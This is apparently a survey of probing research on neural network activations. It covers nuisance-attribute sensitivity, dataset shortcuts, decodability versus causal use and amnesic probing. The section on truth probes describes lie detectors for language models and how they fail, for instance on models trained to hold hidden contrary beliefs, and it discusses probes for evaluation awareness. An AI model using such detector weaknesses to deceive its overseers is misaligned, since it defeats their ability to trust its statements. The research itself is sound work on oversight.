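Both probes score every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. With a cut-off of 0.75, both are also 100% accurate. But if someone rewrites only the comments about the food, $s_1$ does not change, while $s_2$ changes by half the distance between the two service classes. Testing on more reviews would not reveal this difference, even if food and service were uncorrelated in them. One can see it only by holding the service fixed and checking how the food affects the score.

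### How far the nuisance attribute moves real probes

Klein looked for such mixtures in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance attribute:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance attribute | Edits to the nuisance attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | Crowd workers rewrote the review |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns |
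| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | A language model rephrased, e.g. "doesn't work" as "fails" |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | A language model added or removed words such as "I" and "my" |

For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes: ten variants of three fitting methods at each of seven layers. In the main condition, the nuisance attribute agreed with the target in 90% of the training texts. Two further language models then checked each edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted as changing the nuisance attribute and leaving the target alone. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when neither property changes. The measure of sensitivity is

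$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ flips}}{\text{mean difference in score between the two target classes}}.$$

It is 0 for $s_1$ and 0.5 for $s_2$. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance attribute would move the score as far as changing the target would.

In Qwen, the best probe for service sentiment had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it. When only the food sentiment changed, the scores of these probes moved by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between the service classes. The range in Gemma was 0.25 to 0.63. For the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes were equivalent to the best, at an AUROC of about 0.998, yet swapping the gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Negation was the exception among the four, as none of the most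 accurate probes had a sensitivity above 0.12.

A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how sensitive it was to the correlated property. Across settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not identify the sensitive probes either. All the most accurate service probes moved by roughly the full gap when the service sentiment changed, regardless of how they responded when the food sentiment changed.

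The probes' reliance on correlated properties came mainly from the data used to fit them. When Klein made each property agree with sentiment in 90% of the training texts, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The opposite would be expected if natural association were the cause, because in ordinary Amazon reviews negation is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). With uncorrelated training data, the net effect fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews. Some of the effect remained in the service probes. Klein's explanation is that the directions for service and food sentiment lie close together in the activations, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

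The restaurant figures come from 86 edits, because the two checking models rejected most of the 210 available. The filter does not seem to have created the effect, since sensitivity was even higher when Klein used all 210. The negation results are less reliable, because two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text.

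A researcher who has labels for the nuisance attribute can reduce the problem without writing any edits. Klein chose among the probes by their AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For Qwen's service probes, this lowered the chosen probe's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and its ordinary AUROC by 0.012. When Klein also included candidate probes with the food direction projected out, the chosen probe's sensitivity fell to 0.34.

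### Why a probe uses what it does not need

A probe can put weight on a nuisance attribute even when the target is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assumed the best possible conditions for the probe: the activation splits cleanly into features of the concept and other features, and the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

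The reason is that training favours a wide margin between the classes as well as correct answers. Kumar and colleagues analysed max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the same solution on separable data if it is trained for long enough. Suppose a probe predicts gender from a model's activations on biographies, and each activation has just two numbers, a gender feature $g$ and a profession feature $q$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. Most texts state the gender plainly and have $g = 3y$ and $q = -y$. A few only hint at it and have $g = y$ and $q = y$.

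A probe that uses only $g$ and a probe that uses $g + q$ both classify every text correctly. The faint texts lie at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary. The second probe's score is $2y$ for every text, so all texts lie at a distance of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary. Max-margin training therefore chooses the mixed probe, although profession adds nothing to accuracy and points the wrong way in most texts. Profession only needs to agree with gender in the few texts nearest the boundary. This is the condition in Kumar and colleagues' proof, and a researcher looking at overall correlations could easily miss it.

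### Shortcuts in linguistic test sets

In probing for grammar, the correlated property is often the identity of the words. Control tasks measure how much a probe could memorise, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how much of the real test a probe could pass by memorising. In edge probing, a probe labels a stretch of text, or the relation between two stretches, from the activations of the tokens in them. If "Google" appears in the training data only as an organisation, the probe can label it correctly in the test data without using context. Across 17 datasets, the share of test items that a probe could solve this way ranged from 3% for relations between nouns to 98% for one set of part-of-speech tags.

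Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed those items from the tests. On Penn Treebank tags, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% on BERT, and from about 66% to 25% on a randomised BERT. Similar gaps appeared in most of the datasets where lookup had been common. They attribute earlier findings that trained and random networks score alike largely to the datasets, and conclude that a simple probe can show the difference once such items are removed. The exceptions included the task of saying whether two words are grammatically linked, where linear probes did no better on RoBERTa than on its randomised copy (63.9% against 64.2% on the Penn Treebank).

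Probes can also use neighbouring words as a shortcut, even after memorised words are removed. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained small probes to identify the words around a given word from BERT's activation at that word, using a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, compared with about 12% from BERT's input embeddings. A grammar probe given one activation at a time may therefore have information about much of the phrase, and could itself work out the grammar from that.

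Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Neighbouring words do not help a probe predict the arbitrary labels of a control task, and static word vectors contain no information about a word's neighbours in the sentence. A randomised network mixes in some context, but it may preserve the neighbours less well than the trained network does. BERT's large lead on the filtered tags is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment shows that a probe could use this shortcut, but it does not show that probes for grammar actually use it.

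Word meanings can also reveal a sentence's grammar, since a reader who knows what "waiter", "spilled" and "soup" mean can guess how they fit together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this clue by replacing words in test sentences with invented ones that kept the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". This kept the grammatical structure the same, so a probe that reads only syntax should do equally well.

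The probes were trained on normal sentences and did worse on nonsense ones for all three language models. One probe predicts which words are directly linked in the parse tree. Its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. Another probe predicts how many links separate two words. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 fell below a rule that links each word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the weakness may be in the probes. Testing the models fairly would require training the probes on nonsense too, but the researchers had too few invented words to do that.

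### Probes for truth

A reliable probe for truth could serve as a lie detector for language models, so a mistake about what it detects would matter more than the same mistake about a grammar probe. Researchers usually fit truth probes at or near the last token of true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an early truth probe, a small neural network, for LLaMA 30B. After training on other topics, it classified statements about science with 82.6% accuracy. When they negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 52.6%. They concluded that the probe had probably learned a feature that correlates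 with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a geometric reason for this kind of failure. In the models they studied, two directions account for most of the difference between true and false statements:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

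Suppose a probe takes its direction from the difference between the average true and the average false statement, and sees only affirmative ones. It will learn $w = t_G + t_P$. True and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the gap between their scores is

$$w \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right).$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones, which would explain results below 50%.

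Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ distinguished true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier that combined $t_G$ with a correction for negation was 94% accurate on 104 replies from role-played scenes, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide termites. Logistic regression fitted to the same simple statements was 79% accurate. Bürger and colleagues caution that they tested only a limited range of statements and scenes.

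Later tests found other correlated properties that probes read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, includes a logistic regression probe fitted to affirmative and negated statements. In one test, which separates truth from obedience, the user asks Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. One reply is correct but ignores the format, "(13)", and the other is false but follows it, "[11]". The probe's AUROC was 0.07, so it almost always scored the obedient falsehood as truer. Nearly all the other published probes in the study also scored below chance. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer. The new probe scored 1.0 on this test and 0.976 on falsehoods from personas such as a flat-earther.

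Lies that a prompt requests may also be easier to detect than other lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The models' written reasoning confirmed those beliefs. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on prompted lies.

### Directions that depend on the wording

Several groups use probes to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To find the probe's direction, they average the activations over prompts that announce a test and subtract the average over prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score the model by how well this direction separates new examples. The method does not specify how to word the announcement.

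Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings for a test and six for ordinary use, and combined all 36 pairs with the same tasks. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so they were practically identical. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If the method had isolated evaluation awareness, the wording should have mattered little.

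The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion about models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between a model's score and the logarithm of its size. A second pair kept the announcement of the test and changed only the description of ordinary use, and the correlation was −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within the range Noël obtained. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That figure comes from just four models, and it was different in two other model families, though still small.

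More test questions would not help, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wordings, even on generous assumptions. The test set is also flawed because its test items are mostly multiple-choice questions, while its ordinary items are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël concludes only that this method cannot compare models' evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. Researchers build directions for truthfulness and refusal the same way, which is a reason to vary the wording there too.

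### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty, because they cannot compare a test of anxiety directly with anxiety itself. They say a test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the property it is named after. Klein applies this idea to probes. Convergent evidence shows that the score changes when the target property changes, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not change when only a correlated property does. The service probes had convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. Reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, is separate from validity. Noël's directions were almost perfectly repeatable for any one wording, but that did not make them measures of evaluation awareness.

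Before testing whether a probe reads the intended property, a researcher must define that property. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther persona's claims as lies because the same model, as an ordinary assistant, would deny them. Someone who wanted to know what the persona believes would give those claims the opposite label, so a probe that is valid for one purpose would be invalid for the other.

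Klein recommends that anyone who claims to measure a concept name the plausible nuisance attributes and report how sensitive the probe is to each. Passing such a check is evidence only that the probe isn't reading the attribute tested. For example, Cooney's probe reads the model's activations while it answers the question "Did you lie?". On the language model Gemma 4 31B, the probe was almost perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to separate truth from a correlated property. But when they placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, presumably because the probe was responding to some property that nobody had yet named.

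## Information a model carries without using it

A probe can read exactly the right property, pass every comparison with a baseline, and still reveal nothing about how the model reaches its output. A very small network is enough to show this. Suppose the last activation of a film classifier has only two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is +1 if the review is favourable in tone and −1 if it isn't. The second, $h_2$, is +1 if the review names the director and −1 if it doesn't. The network returns

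$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma(3h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability.

| Tone | Director | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Network's output | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | named | +1 | +1 | 0.95 | +1 |
| favourable | not named | +1 | −1 | 0.95 | −1 |
| unfavourable | named | −1 | +1 | 0.05 | +1 |
| unfavourable | not named | −1 | −1 | 0.05 | −1 |

A researcher could set $h_2$ to any value without changing the model's verdict. Even so, a linear probe with weights (0, 1), which reads only $h_2$, identifies the reviews that name the director with 100% accuracy. Rewriting a review's tone does not change the probe's score, so the probe is not detecting sentiment by mistake. Its selectivity would also be high, because two weights are too few to memorise arbitrary labels for a whole vocabulary.

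Observing the network on more reviews might even be misleading. If 90% of favourable reviews name the director and 90% of unfavourable ones do not, the probe's reading agrees with the network's verdict 90% of the time, even though the network does not use that information. Training also creates no pressure to remove $h_2$. As long as its output weight is zero, the loss does not depend on $h_2$, so the gradient with respect to $h_2$ is zero.

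### Training data in which tense cannot help

Nobody knows in advance which information a real network carries without using. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed this problem by building training data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. They trained networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, a standard dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another. They built similar datasets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same networks on samples of equal size in which the property varied.

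One of the four networks represented a sentence by summing its word vectors. The other three were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, and they differed in how they condensed the result into a single vector. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. The words that mattered for the probing task did not recur between its training and test sentences, so memorising words could not explain its success. Always guessing one label would score 50%. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy after training on varied data, then after training on constant data:

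| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Probing accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the networks were trained on data in which the property was constant and therefore useless. In 11 of the 12 comparisons on test pairs that also held the property constant, these networks did better at inference than networks trained on data in which it varied.

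Ravichander and colleagues could not separate the sentences perfectly. Their sorting rules relied on an automatic parser and agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense data. It seems unlikely that such a small share of sentences could keep the probes within a point of their usual accuracy, but a test on real text cannot completely rule this out.

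Ravichander and colleagues therefore also invented a task for which they knew what information was required. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. An LSTM learned the task with 100% accuracy, and a probe on its sentence vectors detected the *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the most frequent label. When the *c* appeared only in pairs where the hypothesis followed, and so indicated the answer, the probe reached 100%.

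A useful property was easier to decode than a useless one, but someone who saw only the 90.3% could not tell whether the property was useful. Smaller networks retained less of the noise, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible. Training the network against an adversary that tried to detect the *c* did not remove it, and a newly trained probe still found it at least 94% of the time at every setting.

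### Where idle information comes from

Some of this information was present before the networks were trained on the task. Ravichander and colleagues had started their networks from GloVe, a public set of static word vectors. When they started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, probing accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the summed vectors and from 82.5% to 61.4% for the averaged LSTM. Much of the tense information the probes detected therefore came from the training that had produced the word vectors. The rest did not depend on whether tense was useful for the task. With random word vectors, the probe on the summed vectors scored 61.3% when the network had been trained on varied tense and 61.4% when it had been trained on constant tense.

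Image networks with random weights, like BERT with random weights, preserve much of the information in their input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify one of the three. A linear probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. On a second set of images, which showed large letters made up of small ones, it could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training a network on one attribute made the others harder to decode than before training, but accuracy stayed above chance.

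The same partial loss of information may occur in the inference task. For the LSTM's last state, accuracy on tense was 80.4% after training on about 70,000 pairs and 74.6% after training on all 393,000.

A language model would rarely erase information about its prompt completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The activation is a real-analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), so the distance between two prompts' activations is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. The first case is impossible because some weights always give the two prompts different activations. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does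 not lead into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. This strongly supports the earlier argument by Pimentel and colleagues that activations contain as much information as the sentence does. If activations keep all the information in the prompt, finding some of it there is not by itself evidence that the model uses it.

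Other unused information is a by-product of the transformer applying the same weights at every position in a text. A computation that helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They divide the training signal behind a feature at a given position into three parts: the error on the next token, the errors on later tokens whose predictions use this position, and everything that reaches the shared weights by other paths.

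The study applied the method to a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts alone. Linear probes can recover the state of the board from the network's activations, including, less accurately, squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the influence of the next-move error was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74 in the study's units). Circuit sharing accounted for 2.93 to 9.91 and later moves for 0.55 to 3.05. The network represented these squares mostly because the same weights served other positions.

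The contribution from later moves is different, because the model doesn't use that information yet but will later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) uses the term pre-caching for computing features at the current token that matter only for later tokens. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, and more in larger ones.

Rofin and colleagues built a task that requires a network to record information before it is useful. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. During the first half, knowing whether the preceding token was "A" doesn't help predict the next token, but the network has to record it to predict the second half. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the training signal from later positions, the networks could not learn the task. A researcher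 who probed the first half and checked only the next prediction would have classed this feature as unused, even though the task depends on it.

### What probes recover and what models answer

A large model's output can be compared with the probe's. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then probed the activations from which the model produces that word. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer identified the object's size with 89% accuracy, against 50% by chance, although the question seldom mentioned size. In photographs, such a probe detected whether a person was present with 94% accuracy when the question was about something else. Properties of background objects in computer-drawn scenes were harder to decode, at 65% to 87%.

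They repeated the probing on the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. Using only the scores for "yes" and "no", the probe predicted the size with 56% accuracy and whether a person was present no better than chance. Using the few hundred highest logits, it predicted whether a person was present with 92% accuracy. The presence of a person therefore affected the scores of words that the model was not going to say, but did not change the answer.

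Sometimes the information a model carries without using it is the correct answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary questions about cause and effect, then tested them on 80 questions whose text stipulates facts contrary to common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the causal direction that the text supports with 96.9% to 100% accuracy, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, with no clear improvement in larger models. Control probes trained on arbitrary labels averaged 64% to 69%, so rote learning explains only part of the probes' accuracy.

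Ding and Zhang concede that the label their probes learned partly coincides with the format of the question, so they wrote stricter items that distinguish causes from correlations and common causes. The probe for a 14-billion-parameter model classified all of these correctly, but the model also answered them all correctly. The stricter items support the claim that activations encode causal direction, but they don't reproduce the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. A probe fitted to one wording transferred poorly to others, averaging 67% accuracy.

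Several other studies report that models hold answers they do not give:

- In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. Chance was about 2%.
- *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) fitted one probe to the correct option and another to the option the model would choose. Both were decodable, and they often diverged.
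- *Inside-Out* (2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions from the activations. In 9% of questions this ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

A probe is in effect a second output layer trained on labelled examples of exactly the question at issue, so when it outperforms the model's own answers, that doesn't necessarily show that the model knows the answer and fails to say it. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, show how much this training can matter. They studied whether a user's request requires a software agent to get outside information, do computation, or change anything in the world. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the same models, prompted with definitions and four examples, did so for 54% to 69%.

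The probes, however, were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. A classifier that counted words, trained on the same requests with no access to any model, scored 83%. It also beat the models' answers, so a probe's higher score is not enough to show that the models carry information they cannot express. The activations did add something, since the probes scored 58% to 62% on requests with misleading wording, while the word counter scored 39%. That lead is smaller than the gap between the probes and the models' answers. Choo and colleagues caution that a trained probe and a prompt are different forms of access, and that they did not test whether the models use the labels to choose tools.

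The choice of score can also inflate the gap between a probe and the model's behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points, with a probe that separated hazardous from harmless cases at an AUROC of 98.2%. The model detected 65 hazards and missed 79, a detection rate of 45%, so the gap appears to be the probe's AUROC minus the model's detection rate. These scores are not comparable, because only the detection rate depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

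### Use depends on the task

Defenders of probing can reply that information is only ever unused with respect to a particular output. If the toy network is given a second output, $p(\text{director named}) = \sigma(3h_2)$, it now uses $h_2$, although neither the activation nor the probe has changed. Fedzechkina and colleagues make a similar point about general-purpose models, which must be able to answer follow-up questions about any part of an image. Discarding information that the current question doesn't require would make them worse at answering the next one.

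Ding and Zhang's results support the reply. On items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B answered the plain causal question correctly 26.3% of the time, but 98.8% of the time when given the two causal directions as options A and B. Information that barely showed in the answers in one format determined them in the other. It may also have affected the model's other predictions in the first format, even when the answer did not express it. When Ding and Zhang removed a causal direction from the activations, the model's predictions for a question and its reversed twin became almost identical, at least on commonsense items.

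Belinkov accepts, as do Ravichander and colleagues, that a probe is informative for someone who plans to reuse a network's activations in another task. This does not justify using a probe's accuracy to infer how the network performs its present task.

Decodability and use are somewhat related, though. Belinkov cites one study in which models were more likely to rely on a property the more easily a probe could extract it. Hermann and Lampinen found something similar when they trained networks on images in which two attributes predicted the label equally well. The networks came to represent mainly the attribute that had been easier to decode before training. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a model uses a property when the probing score is high, but this suspicion can often be wrong. In other work that Belinkov reviews, experimenters removed decodable properties and saw little change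 in behaviour.

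## Testing use by removing or editing the decoded information

An experimenter can test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes by removing that information from the activations or by editing the activations to encode something false about the input.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a general test and applied it to BERT, which learns by predicting words from their context. To test whether BERT uses parts of speech, for example, they took four steps:

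1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the part of speech from the activation. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per tag.
2. Project every activation onto the null space of $W$, which removes everything the classifier responds to:
$$\tilde{h} = Ph, \qquad P = I - W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} W, \qquad \text{so that } W\tilde{h} = 0.$$
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier is within one percentage point of always guessing the most frequent tag.
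4. Pass the result to the layer that predicts words, and compare BERT's accuracy with its accuracy before the removal.

Here $(\cdot)^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. If $W$ has a single row, this is the ordinary ablation of one direction. One round is rarely enough because other directions can still predict the tag after the first classifier's directions are removed. The repeated procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from earlier work on removing bias from models.

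Removing hundreds of directions could harm a network regardless of what they represented. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, and concluded that BERT uses a property only if the random removal did less damage. They also added the correct labels, as extra numbers, to the activations left after removing the property, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label information is enough to account for the damage.

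The experiment tested six properties at BERT's last layer. Before any property was removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
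| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the 59% that always guessing the same label would achieve, but BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (below 0.1 in absolute value, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Elazar and colleagues caution that the effects are hard to compare because different numbers of directions were removed for different properties. The phrase boundary result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a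 high probing score implies that the model uses the information.

That result also depends on whether the word is hidden. When the experimenters hid it, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries a little in the task it learned. For grammatical relations, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so that comparison supports no conclusion.

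The kinds of mistake BERT made are better evidence than the overall drop. With the word hidden and the 12 tags removed, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one set of sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such mistakes if BERT had lost the information that a grammatical word belonged in the gap. General damage would be unlikely to affect grammatical words so much more than nouns.

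Removal did not always do the most harm at the layers where probes were most accurate. In the hidden-word setting, removing the 12 tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes decoded the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

### Removing less

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little for the output layer to work with. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with gentler methods. Mean projection takes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for all the others, and projects those directions out. LEACE also removes a small label-based subspace, with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell gives BERT's word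 accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal:

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In this rerun, INLP failed its own control for two of the three properties, because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. The gentler methods passed for all three. Their results support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but show a much smaller effect. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with about 85 under INLP.

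In both versions of the test, the random control matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the activation lies along them. Activations vary along the differences between class averages, while a random direction in 768 dimensions typically captures very little of that variation. Removing twelve random directions is therefore a weak control. The check with restored labels helps address this weakness, because restoring the labels after mean projection brought accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties.

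### Brackets

No one can list everything that BERT needs in order to predict a word. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where the relevant information is known exactly. Their networks learned to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where a closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. They examined three quantities:

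- Depth is the number of brackets currently open. It runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example.
- Distance is the number of links between two symbols in the tree that the nesting forms.
- The current open bracket is the one that has to close next.

The networks were transformers with two layers and one attention head. The basic task had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, and harder variants had up to 40 types and a depth of 18. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners and found that it was at least 98.2% on the basic task and above 99.8% on the harder variants.

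Linear probes could decode all three quantities to some degree. Predicted depth had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth on ordinary test strings, 0.38 on unusually deep strings and 0.18 on unusually long ones. The correlations for distance were 0.35, 0.19 and 0.18. Distance was at best weakly decodable, since the probe's squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average. A probe identified the current open bracket with 100% accuracy on all three sets of strings. This bracket was also visible in the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% if attention had been uniform.

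Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each quantity. For depth and distance, they projected the probes' directions out of the activations. For the current open bracket, they set the score of a single attention link to minus infinity, so the closing position received nothing directly from the matching bracket.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions | about 0 |
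| Remove two distance directions | 0.000 |
| Remove two random directions | −0.197 |
| Mask attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Mask attention to a random position | −0.014 |

The distance result held only when the experimenters removed few directions. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions lowered performance by 0.015, but removing 16 lowered it by 0.316 and removing 32 by 0.458. Removing random directions lowered it more in each case (by 0.485, 0.625 and 0.751).

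Activation patching showed where the network retrieves the matching bracket. The experimenters changed an opening bracket to the wrong type, kept the cases where this caused a mistake at the closing position, and pasted in activations from the correct run. Pasting at the closing position before the second layer's attention never repaired the answer, while pasting after it always did. The architecture guarantees the later recovery, because everything that follows at that position depends only on the restored activation. The evidence comes from the earlier failure, which shows that the closing position had not yet received the information.

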